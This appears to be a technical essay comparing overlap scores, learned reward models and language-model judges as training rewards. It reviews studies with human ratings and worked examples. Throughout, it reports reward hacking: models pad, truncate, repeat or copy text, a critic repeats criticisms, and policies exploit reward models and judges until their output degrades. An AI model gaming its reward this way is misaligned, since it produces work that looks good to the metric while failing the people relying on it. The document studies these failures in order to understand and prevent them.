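The model trained on ROUGE-L alone got the highest scores in the first two columns and the lowest ratings from people. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race begins with two good sentences, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It ends with "And". This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the imitation model's version and 44.00 for the mixed model's. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

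The mixed model complicates the case against ROUGE, since it beat pure imitation on both human ratings. Its advantage of about 0.3 points is small next to the 2.6 points of readability that the ROUGE-only model lost, but it suggests that ROUGE can help when imitation keeps the text readable. The combination didn't prevent factual errors, though. The mixed model's Formula 1 summary is grammatical but includes the nonsensical claim that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

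Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found the same failure with a different network in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but when three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles, average readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries often started sensibly and then became meaningless. Scialom and colleagues describe all their reward-trained models as using the same form of mixed loss, which combines the reward with imitation, so adding some imitation is probably not a reliable fix.

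They also compared ROUGE-L's ranking of summaries with the human ratings collected for Paulus and colleagues. Its rank correlation was 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A third of those summaries came from the model trained on ROUGE-L, which may have lowered the correlation, but a reward used in training has to score text from a model that is being trained on it.

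### Higher BLEU without better ratings

The translation system described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) is a milder case, and its engineers took precautions. Its reward, GLEU, is similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, computes precision and recall over them, and takes the smaller of the two, so a translation can't score well just by being very long or very short. The engineers also kept an imitation term in the loss.

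The tuning raised a single model's BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 for English–German. The engineers then combined eight English–French models and asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Tuning had raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

The paper gives three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. An older phrase-based system in the same comparison had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87. The untuned neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher and was rated 0.59 points higher. At that rate, the extra 0.81 BLEU from tuning should have added roughly 0.14 to the rating, a difference raters could easily miss over 500 sentences. The result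 is therefore weak evidence that tuning on BLEU does harm, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. The engineers left the tuning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

### How a model can raise each score

**Padding and truncation.** Whether a score favours long or short answers depends on how it combines precision and recall. For ROUGE-1, the F1 score is 2M/(m + n), where M is the number of matching words, m the length of the reference and n the length of the answer. Suppose the model can add one more word, with probability q of matching the reference. The expected score rises when

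$$\frac{2(M+q)}{m+n+1} > \frac{2M}{m+n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{M}{m+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

So adding a word raises the expected F1 score whenever the word's chance of a match is more than half the current score. For a news summary with an F1 of 0.4, that means any word with a better than 20 per cent chance, which many common words have whether or not they form a sentence. The stray "And" in the Formula 1 summary did match a word in the reference.

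A model rewarded on recall alone can pad its output without penalty, because an extra word never lowers the score. If the reward is precision alone, stopping early is often best, because another word raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds the current precision. The drug example shows both effects. The reference is again "the drug does not cause sleepiness", and the first three columns use ROUGE-L.

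| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the drug does" (truncated) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "the drug does not cause sleepiness the drug does cause sleepiness" (padded) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| "the drug does cause sleepiness" (false) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| "it will not make you drowsy" (correct) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

F1 and GLEU take away some of the benefit of padding and truncation, but the correct paraphrase still comes last in every column.

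Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained an image-captioning model on the overlap score CIDEr and found that 46.44 per cent of its captions ended in fragments such as "with a" or "of a". One caption was "a tall building with a clock tower with a". *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) explains that CIDEr penalises captions that are too short, so a model can raise its score by padding them with common phrases.

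When Guo and colleagues cut off the meaningless endings, CIDEr fell from 101.8 to 96.1. Training by imitation alone had reached 89.8, so the endings accounted for almost half of the apparent gain. They also built a version that could write only word sequences common in human captions. Volunteers preferred its captions to those of an ordinary CIDEr-trained model 400 times to 251, with 349 ties, although the restricted version scored lower on CIDEr.

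**Repetition.** BLEU and ROUGE limit how often a repeated word can match, but some other scores don't. SPICE, a caption score, converts sentences into lists of objects, attributes and relations and compares the lists. It follows human ratings more closely than the overlap scores do, but it ignores grammar and, according to the 2021 review, allows duplicates. When Liu and colleagues trained on SPICE alone, the model wrote captions containing "a bus on the street with a bus on the street". BERTScore's precision formula has no limit either, so any number of answer tokens can match the same reference token.

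Repetition also matters for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives failed attempts partial credit for steps that resemble a reference run. Raw similarity would also reward retries and routine navigation steps, which match the reference without making progress, so each reference step can earn credit only once, and credit can only move forward through the run.

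**Copying.** When references resemble the source text, a model can score well by copying the source. The first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article get a ROUGE-1 of 39.2 as a summary, higher than the 38.30 of the imitation model that Paulus and colleagues trained. The broken Formula 1 summary copied "It capped a miserable weekend for the Briton" from the article. Copying an article's opening isn't always a bad way to summarise news, but it gets the same ROUGE score whether or not it suits the reader. Copying works less well on New York Times articles, whose abstracts use more paraphrase. The first sentences of those articles reached a ROUGE-1 recall of 28.6, against 42.94 for the mixed model.

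**Generic text.** Embedding similarity is open to text that merely sounds right. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. They found that cosine similarity was generally high between any two explanations, so even an explanation of the wrong topic would start with a good score. Their reward therefore subtracts the answer's similarity to an average explanation:

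$$R = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{reference}}) - \cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{average}})\big]$$

An answer that matched the average exactly would score zero or less. Pappone and colleagues do not report a model that exploited the uncorrected score, so this is evidence of a weakness but not yet of actual gaming. Learned metrics can have a more extreme version of the problem, in which one sentence scores well against almost any reference.

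### A critic that repeated itself

A score that matches arguments instead of words can still have these flaws. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models as critics that compare two answers, write criticisms of them and choose the better one. A critic can choose correctly for bad reasons, so they also rewarded critics for writing criticisms similar to a person's. Another language model extracted the points from both sets of criticisms and measured how well they matched.

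Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall, the share of the points in the human criticism that the critic also made. The critic learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its training reward and lowered its benchmark results. They then tried F1 and a network that predicted the similarity reward where no human criticisms were available. In long training runs, the critic learned to repeat identical criticisms, and its responses became far too long. The similarity reward rose, but the reward for choosing the right answer fell.

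Repetition can raise F1. Suppose a person made two points and the critic makes one of them plus a wrong one. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the critic writes the correct point four times and every copy counts as a match, precision rises to 4/5 and F1 to 0.62. Wang and colleagues gave the similarity reward only when F1 was above 0.5, so the critic would get the reward just by repeating itself. To prevent this, they told the model that measured similarity to check for repeated arguments first. BLEU has blocked the same trick since 2002 by limiting repeated matches.

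Recall had looked like the best choice before training. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, the strongest grading model agreed with the labels 94 per cent of the time when it used recall over all the points, and 86 per cent when it used F1. Those critiques came from models that had not been trained on the score, so the test couldn't show how a critic would change when trained on it.

The similarity reward did help in the final version, which gave it only when the critic also chose the right answer. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the critic scored 63.4 per cent with the similarity reward and 61.6 per cent without it.

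### The reply: weak models and long training

Much of this evidence is old, and defenders of overlap rewards can reply that the failures came from weak models and too much training. The summarisers and captioners of 2016 to 2019 learned most of their language from one dataset. A modern model is trained on far more text and almost never produces fragments like "In 11 races. . The race", so training on overlap scores has few of them to reinforce. A KL penalty, which the ROUGE-only summariser lacked, makes them even less likely. Developers can also stop training before the output gets worse.

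Even the old experiments partly support the reply. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge captions for 492 images. The judges rated 38 per cent of the imitation model's captions as at least "okay", and significantly more of those from two models trained on combined scores, so training on overlap had improved the captions. One model was trained on a blend of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, the other on SPICE plus CIDEr. The first scored higher on every standard overlap measure, but people preferred the second by four percentage points.

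The critics that repeated themselves fit only half of the reply. Their repetition appeared late in training, but they began as capable reasoning models with billions of parameters. Failure can also come early. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write summaries close to 20 characters long. Less than one per cent of the way through the dataset, the model was filling its whole length limit with random numbers. That reward measured length, not overlap, and the KL penalty was very weak, so the case shows only how quickly a small modern model can collapse under an easily computed score.

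Recent experiments with overlap rewards give mixed results:

- Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, trained models to answer questions about recorded speech. Using BLEU as the reward beat SFT on every automatic score. Using ROUGE-L left BLEU at 37.95, below the 40.88 that SFT reached, so the gains still depended partly on which score they trained on. Training diverged without a KL penalty. No people rated the answers, so it's unclear how much the quality improved.
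- Li and colleagues trained two modern models on ROUGE-L for a single pass through the data and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 3.21 to 2.62, and the one with 3 billion from 3.59 to 3.37. Both still scored above versions trained by SFT on the same references, which got 2.57 and 2.59, so the references may have caused part of the damage.
- Pappone and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on ROUGE-L plus rewards for correct answers and proper format. Language-model judges rated it 22 Elo points above the model it started from, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The added rewards could account for a gain that small.

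The larger of the two models that Li and colleagues trained lost less quality, as we would expect if the reply is right. Elmakies and colleagues also trained two sizes, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, but had only automatic scores to compare them. Comparisons across the three studies are unreliable because the tasks and judges differed. To test the first half of the reply properly, researchers would need to train models of different strengths on the same score, with good references. Chang and colleagues come closest with BLEUBERI, where they found BLEU surprisingly effective for training models to follow instructions. Testing the second half requires human ratings at several stages as optimisation gets stronger. Stiennon and colleagues collected such ratings for ROUGE using best-of-n selection.

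## The case for rewards learned from human judgements

If overlap scores are the weak point, developers can replace them with a reward learned from human judgements. Such a reward should match people's preferences more often than ROUGE does, and a model trained on it should write text that people prefer. It can also rate an answer above the reference, as a person might, whereas no answer can beat the reference on ROUGE, however poor the reference is.

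### Learning from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2019, using ratings that other researchers had collected for summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four summaries from neural networks and one from a human writer, and five crowd workers rated each summary. ROUGE-L's rank correlation with the average ratings was only 0.27. Four-word BLEU and the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings both reached 0.31, so comparing embeddings helped little.

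A training reward mainly needs to pick out the best answers. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39 per cent of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met this definition.

Their learned reward needs no reference summary. BERT turns the article and the summary into vectors, and a small trained network turns these into a score. On summaries not used in training, the score's correlation with the human ratings was 0.51, and 56 per cent of the summaries it identified as good really were.

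Böhm and colleagues then trained a summariser on this reward and compared it with the same system trained on ROUGE. The learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20. The test was small, with three raters and 20 articles. The system trained on the learned reward got the higher rating on 15 articles, and the ROUGE-trained system did on three. Some of the gain probably came from less repetition, since six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the other system's.

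### Learning from comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much larger experiment in 2020. They hired people to read Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and choose the better one. The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

To build the reward model, they took a language model already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. They trained it to minimise

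$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where y_w is the summary that the labeller chose and y_l is the other one. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so the loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the labeller's choice. Böhm and colleagues got their best results with the same loss, written differently, because

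$$\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Suppose a labeller compares the two answers about the drug and chooses the correct "it will not make you drowsy" over the false "the drug does cause sleepiness". A reward model that scored them as ROUGE-L does, at 0.17 and 0.91, would give the labeller's choice a probability of 32 per cent, for a loss of 1.13. Training would raise the correct answer's score and lower the false one's. If the correct answer scored 2 points higher, the probability would be 88 per cent and the loss 0.13. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore could, and did, shift the scores so that the human-written references averaged zero.

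They then trained the summariser with PPO on the KL-penalised objective derived earlier, starting from the supervised model and using β = 0.05 in the main runs.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model about ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43 per cent of the time. A larger version of the first model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 65 per cent of comparisons with the references after a correction for length. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

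A reward for similarity to reference summaries is limited by the quality of those references. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, labellers gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7, while an article's first three sentences got 6.23. The copied sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length, at 5.68. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the copied sentences won by a wide margin. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, and in ten it included information that wasn't in the article. A model that reproduced the references word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score, but labellers would, on average, rate its summaries below the articles' first three sentences.

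### How agreement changed as summaries improved

For each score, Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the higher-scoring summary in a pair was the one a labeller picked. Both summaries came from the same model, and guessing would match the labeller 50 per cent of the time.

| Source of the summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model, 1.3 billion | Reward model, 6.7 billion | Another labeller |
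|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion | 57.7 | 54.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 56.9 | 56.9 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion | 49.9 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 60.4 |

The summaries in the last row were harder to tell apart, and even labellers agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time. Between the second and third rows, ROUGE and the larger reward model each lost about seven points. This left ROUGE no better than guessing and worse than choosing the longer summary. The larger reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with one another, even though the summaries came from a policy trained to score well on it. The smaller reward model was barely better than choosing the longer summary.

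Stiennon and colleagues then used each score to select the best of up to 2,048 summaries per post sampled from a supervised model (best-of-n selection), and asked labellers to compare the selected summaries with the references. As the number of samples grew, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by the reward models did, and its best result was much worse.

This is good evidence against ROUGE, but the comparison has two limits. The labellers who judged the results came from the same workforce that supplied the training data, so the reward model had learned their particular tastes. ROUGE is also a weak baseline. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that Stiennon and colleagues did not test the meaning-based metrics that already existed, so their experiment can't show that a reward model beats every similarity score.

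ROUGE continued to underrate better summaries after 2020. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that people substantially prefer the summaries that models such as GPT-3 write from a prompt to those of older fine-tuned systems, even though the prompted summaries get lower ROUGE scores.

### How the learned reward failed

A reward model is also a proxy, and too much training against it can make summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies on an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers liked the summaries more after light training. With further training, they liked the summaries less, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' choices. Later researchers fitted scaling laws to this kind of decline.

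Nearly all the published summaries from the over-trained policy repeat the same strange stock phrases while keeping the rough gist of the post. In one reference summary, a landlord has not repaired a fridge for a month. The policy's version begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ends "pls halp". This policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, whereas the two final policies stopped at 18 and 14. The collapse shows that the reward model was unsafe to use without a restraint, but the final policies were far from that point.

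Milder flaws were visible without any extra training. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and when the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time. The larger reward model gave the new version a higher score only 63 to 66 per cent of the time, because it favoured longer summaries. It also gave a post's title a higher score when the title was written twice in about 42 per cent of cases. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary usually raised the smaller reward model's score, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where such questions are common, so the model had probably learned to associate them with good summaries.

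The reward model was much better than overlap scores at detecting when a summary mixed up who did what. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher about 97 per cent of the time. ROUGE would barely distinguish the two versions, because they contain almost the same words.

Developers can also repair a reward model by collecting more judgements. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model partly on comparisons that included summaries from policies trained on the earlier one, so the new model could learn to penalise what those policies had exploited. Developers can't correct ROUGE this way because its formula is fixed. But new judgements only help if they are sound. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers often disagreed with the researchers about quality and favoured summaries that copied heavily from the source.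 Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers closely and checking their work, which raised the cost.

### A small rater inside GRPO

In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to newer models with PrefBERT, a learned metric with 150 million parameters. It takes a reference and an answer together as input and predicts a rating. They trained it on about 19,000 answers, each with a rating s from 1 to 5, which they describe as human ratings. They rescaled each rating to (s − 1)/4, which lies between 0 and 1, and minimised the squared error of the predictions.

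They then trained the same language model with GRPO on four rewards: PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM-Llama-3B, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference pairs. GPT-4 graded the answers on the full test set. Four of the paper's authors graded and ranked answers to 150 of the prompts, without seeing which model had written them.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | GPT-4 grade | Human grade | Human grade of 4 or 5 | Human win rate | Words per answer |
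|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38% | 12.6% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42% | 17.1% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41% | 16.4% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51% | 17.4% | 258 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 32% | 14.8% | 710 |

PrefBERT beat both similarity scores, but the human evaluation supports this less strongly than GPT-4's grades do. PrefBERT's average human grade was only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's, and its win rate was almost the same. The clearest difference was in the share of answers graded 4 or 5. The reported averages are doubtful, because PrefBERT's average of 3.36 is lower than its grade on each of the three datasets in the test (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). A plain average across the datasets would be 3.55 for PrefBERT and 3.2 for ROUGE-L, so the gap could be seven times as large as reported. The graders also had a stake in the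 result.

The case for learned rewards does not hold for every reward model. GRM-Llama-3B was trained on preferences, yet people graded the policy trained with it far below the one trained on ROUGE-L. Its reward rose with answer length, and by step 60 of training the policy's answers had reached the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 gave these long answers the highest average grade of the group, so an evaluation that relied only on GPT-4 would have missed the failure.

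PrefBERT may have its own quirks. The model trained with it used Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, in 81 per cent of answers, up from 29 per cent before training, and the graders found this easier to read. Training with PrefBERT also does not guarantee accuracy. Asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the starting model described a film actor and the PrefBERT-trained model described the founder of a furniture company. Li and colleagues praised the second answer for its depth and context but did not discuss which answer was true.

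### Similarity against newer judges

Many developers now use a large language model as a judge instead of training a separate network on human ratings. Studies comparing such judges with similarity rewards have had conflicting results about which works better.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has one of the closer comparisons between a similarity score and a language-model judge. The task is to reconstruct a text from the internal activations it produced in a language model. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. One version selected the pairs by BERTScore, and others by a language model's judgement of whether the output kept the gist or the details of the source. Each version used about 18,000 pairs. The judge-based versions did substantially better on both tests of whether questions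 about the text could be answered from the output, despite lower BERTScores. Selecting pairs by BERTScore brought no comparable gain. This is striking because a similarity score should suit a task in which the source text is the one right answer.

Pappone and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment with medical-school entrance questions. They compared four rewards for the explanation and left the other rewards unchanged.

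| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity plus ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Language-model judge | 1481 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows corresponds to a win rate of about 60 per cent. Results with the judge reward also varied more between runs. However, language models produced these ratings too. Accuracy on reasoning questions was almost identical for the embedding, ROUGE-L and judge rewards, at about 58 per cent. The references were step-by-step explanations written by tutors, which probably helped the similarity scores.

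A weak judge is easy to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the exact answer check for school maths problems with a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. A KL penalty and a penalty on large gradients both limited the problem, and the gradient penalty gave better final accuracy.

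Gehrmann showed that a larger model is not always a better judge. On difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, picked the one people had rated higher 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o. On Chinese-to-English pairs, it did so only 59 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for GPT-4o. Gehrmann also tested whether models could tell if an article supported the content of its summary. A dedicated metric trained on human judgements of that question did better than every general model tested, including GPT-5. These results support learning from human judgements of the particular task, though accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show whether a score will remain reliable in training.

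References can help learned judges too. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reward models judged legal answers significantly better when they could also read a reference, and attributed this to the statutes and precedents that narrow down the right answer. PrefBERT also uses references as evidence when judging quality.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how much care a learned reward still needs. Its developers used a language model judge as the main source of reward in GRPO. The judge compared each new answer with a fixed answer to the same prompt on nine criteria and chose one of five levels of preference. The developers kept the two answers in the same order for all samples of a prompt, so any bias towards the first or second position cancelled when GRPO compared the samples. They also subtracted a length penalty because the judge favoured long answers.

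Even so, their first recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge, and the second stopped improving early. The final recipe kept improving throughout training. From their internal rankings, the developers predicted that the finished model would win 56.5 per cent of comparisons with GLM 5.2, a rival model, and human raters preferred it in 56.3 per cent. A learned reward can therefore work in a current model, but Beam's developers needed several attempts and separate checks to make it work.

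### What each reward costs

The rewards differ in how much human judgement they need and in how much computing it takes to score an answer.

| Reward | Data for training the scorer | Scoring network | Needs a reference for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU or ROUGE | None | None | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues | 2,500 rated summaries | BERT-Large plus a small network | No |
| PrefBERT | 19,000 rated answers | 150 million parameters | Yes |
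| GRM-Llama-3B | 80,000 preference pairs | 3 billion parameters | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues, larger model | 64,832 comparisons | 6.7 billion parameters | No |

Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling and about 320 GPU-days to train their larger policy. The GPU figure overstates the extra compute a reward model requires, because a policy trained on ROUGE would also have to generate and learn from its own summaries. Labelling is the main extra expense, and it has diminishing returns. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to collect an equally expensive set of human-written summaries for SFT, so they could not say whether the money would have been better spent there.

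Once trained, though, a reward model can grade far more answers than people did. In each main run it scored a million summaries, or about 15 for every human comparison. Training could also use posts that had no suitable reference summary, which raised the number available from about 123,000 to 288,000.

A flawed reward can also slow training. Training the 3-billion-parameter policy on GRM-Llama-3B took ten hours longer than training it on the other rewards, which Li and colleagues attribute to the policy generating longer and longer answers. PrefBERT, a scorer one-twentieth the size, mostly avoided this problem.

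Some developers combine the two kinds of reward to save money. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) trained a reward model on preference pairs and added BLEU, instead of using an expensive language-model judge:

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{BLEU}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The last term is a penalty for output in the wrong format. BLEU can affect the reward substantially despite its weight of 0.05, because the paper measures BLEU from 0 to 100, while the reward model's score usually lies between −3 and 3. A gain of 20 BLEU points adds a full point of reward, which is enough to outweigh a moderate preference in the learned score.

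## The case that overlap scores are enough with good references

BLEU and ROUGE are not trained, so all their information about quality comes from the reference. Summarisation models in 2017 had one short human summary per article to match. Today a developer can have a strong language model write a full reference answer to almost any prompt. In BLEUBERI (NeurIPS 2025), Chang and colleagues argue that this largely fixes overlap rewards, and that with good references and a capable starting model, training on BLEU works about as well as training on a reward model.

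### Agreement with human choices

Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. They used 889 conversations, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. Several language models then wrote reference answers to the same questions.

| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with the user |
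|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 77.6 per cent in its detailed results and 75.6 per cent in its introduction. BLEU with five references was only 3.4 points below even the higher figure, a difference of about 30 of the 889 pairs.

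ROUGE did much worse than this in the 2020 summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, but their pairs were harder to rank because both summaries came from the same model. Chatbot Arena pairs usually come from different models, and leaving out ties removes the closest ones. GRPO compares several answers from a single model, so its comparisons are more like those in the summarisation experiment.

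The table also shows that BLEU's performance depends heavily on the reference. With a reference from a very small model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer. Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, but its references were less useful than Claude's, probably because they were too long. They were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement fell as this mismatch in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78.

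On a larger set of 18,219 conversations, with Claude's answers as references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer but share no words.

### What a second reference adds

With several references, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if any one of them contains it:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_y(g),\ \max_j \text{count}_{r_j}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_y(g)}$$

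Here g runs over the n-grams of the answer y, and r_j is the j-th reference. The brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the answer.

The drug example shows why this helps. Suppose a second reference, "it does not make you drowsy", joins "the drug does not cause sleepiness". Chang and colleagues used smoothed BLEU. A common way to smooth it is to add one to the number of matches and to the total for each length of run, which gives these scores:

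| Answer | First reference only | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| "the drug does cause sleepiness" (false) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| "it will not make you drowsy" (correct) | 0.22 | 0.64 |

The correct answer now scores higher than the false one, because it shares "not make you drowsy" with the second reference. But the false answer keeps its score, and would still beat any correct paraphrase that resembled neither reference. Adding references makes BLEU less likely to give a good answer a low score, but doesn't make it better at detecting bad answers.

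### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them related to writing, from a public dataset called Tulu 3. Each prompt came with a reference answer. People had written about 45 per cent of these answers, and language models had written the rest. For each starting model, Chang and colleagues kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass through these prompts, sampling eight answers to each and using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward.

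GPT-4.1-mini graded the trained models on four benchmarks of conversation and instruction following. These are the averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
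| The developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On the larger Qwen model, BLEU scored only 1.3 points below the reward model. The whole gap came from one benchmark, MT-Bench, which has just 80 questions. On the other three benchmarks, the two rewards were within 0.6 points of each other. The gap was wider on the smaller Qwen model. On Llama, BLEU scored slightly higher than the reward model, but one pass of SFT beat both. Random rewards gave the Qwen models little or nothing, so BLEU carried useful information.

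The comparison with SFT is less favourable to BLEU when both methods train for the same number of steps. One pass of SFT takes far fewer update steps than one pass of GRPO, since GRPO trains on eight answers for each prompt. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for the same 1,250 steps, it overtook BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and by 3.9 on the smaller one. They rightly say that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, but even with equal steps SFT uses less compute, because it doesn't generate answers during training. The results are better evidence that BLEU can replace a reward model than that it improves on SFT.

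Training on BLEU also worked about as well as training on the reward model for the creative tasks in one benchmark, although matching a single reference might seem likely to suppress creativity, since a request for a story has many good answers. The larger Qwen model's score on these tasks rose from 51.3 to 66.7 with BLEU and to 67.2 with the reward model, though a language model again did the grading.

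Training on BLEU did not produce the broken text seen in the 2017 summarisers. After BLEU training, about 15 per cent of short phrases in the larger Qwen model's answers were repetitions, compared with 20 per cent after one pass of SFT and 13 per cent with the reward model. The BLEU-trained model did begin 27 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!". Fewer than one per cent of the references contain the word, so copying them can't explain it. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. The model trained on the reward model also tended to open with "Sure!".

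### Facts and human ratings

A high grade from GPT-4.1-mini may reflect a pleasing style, so Chang and colleagues also measured factual accuracy. They used VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. If the search supports S of an answer's C claims, the answer's score is

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

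where K is the typical number of claims in an answer for that dataset. An answer therefore needs enough supported claims as well as few unsupported ones. The scores below are for the larger Qwen model, from 0 to 100.

| Questions | SFT, one pass | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

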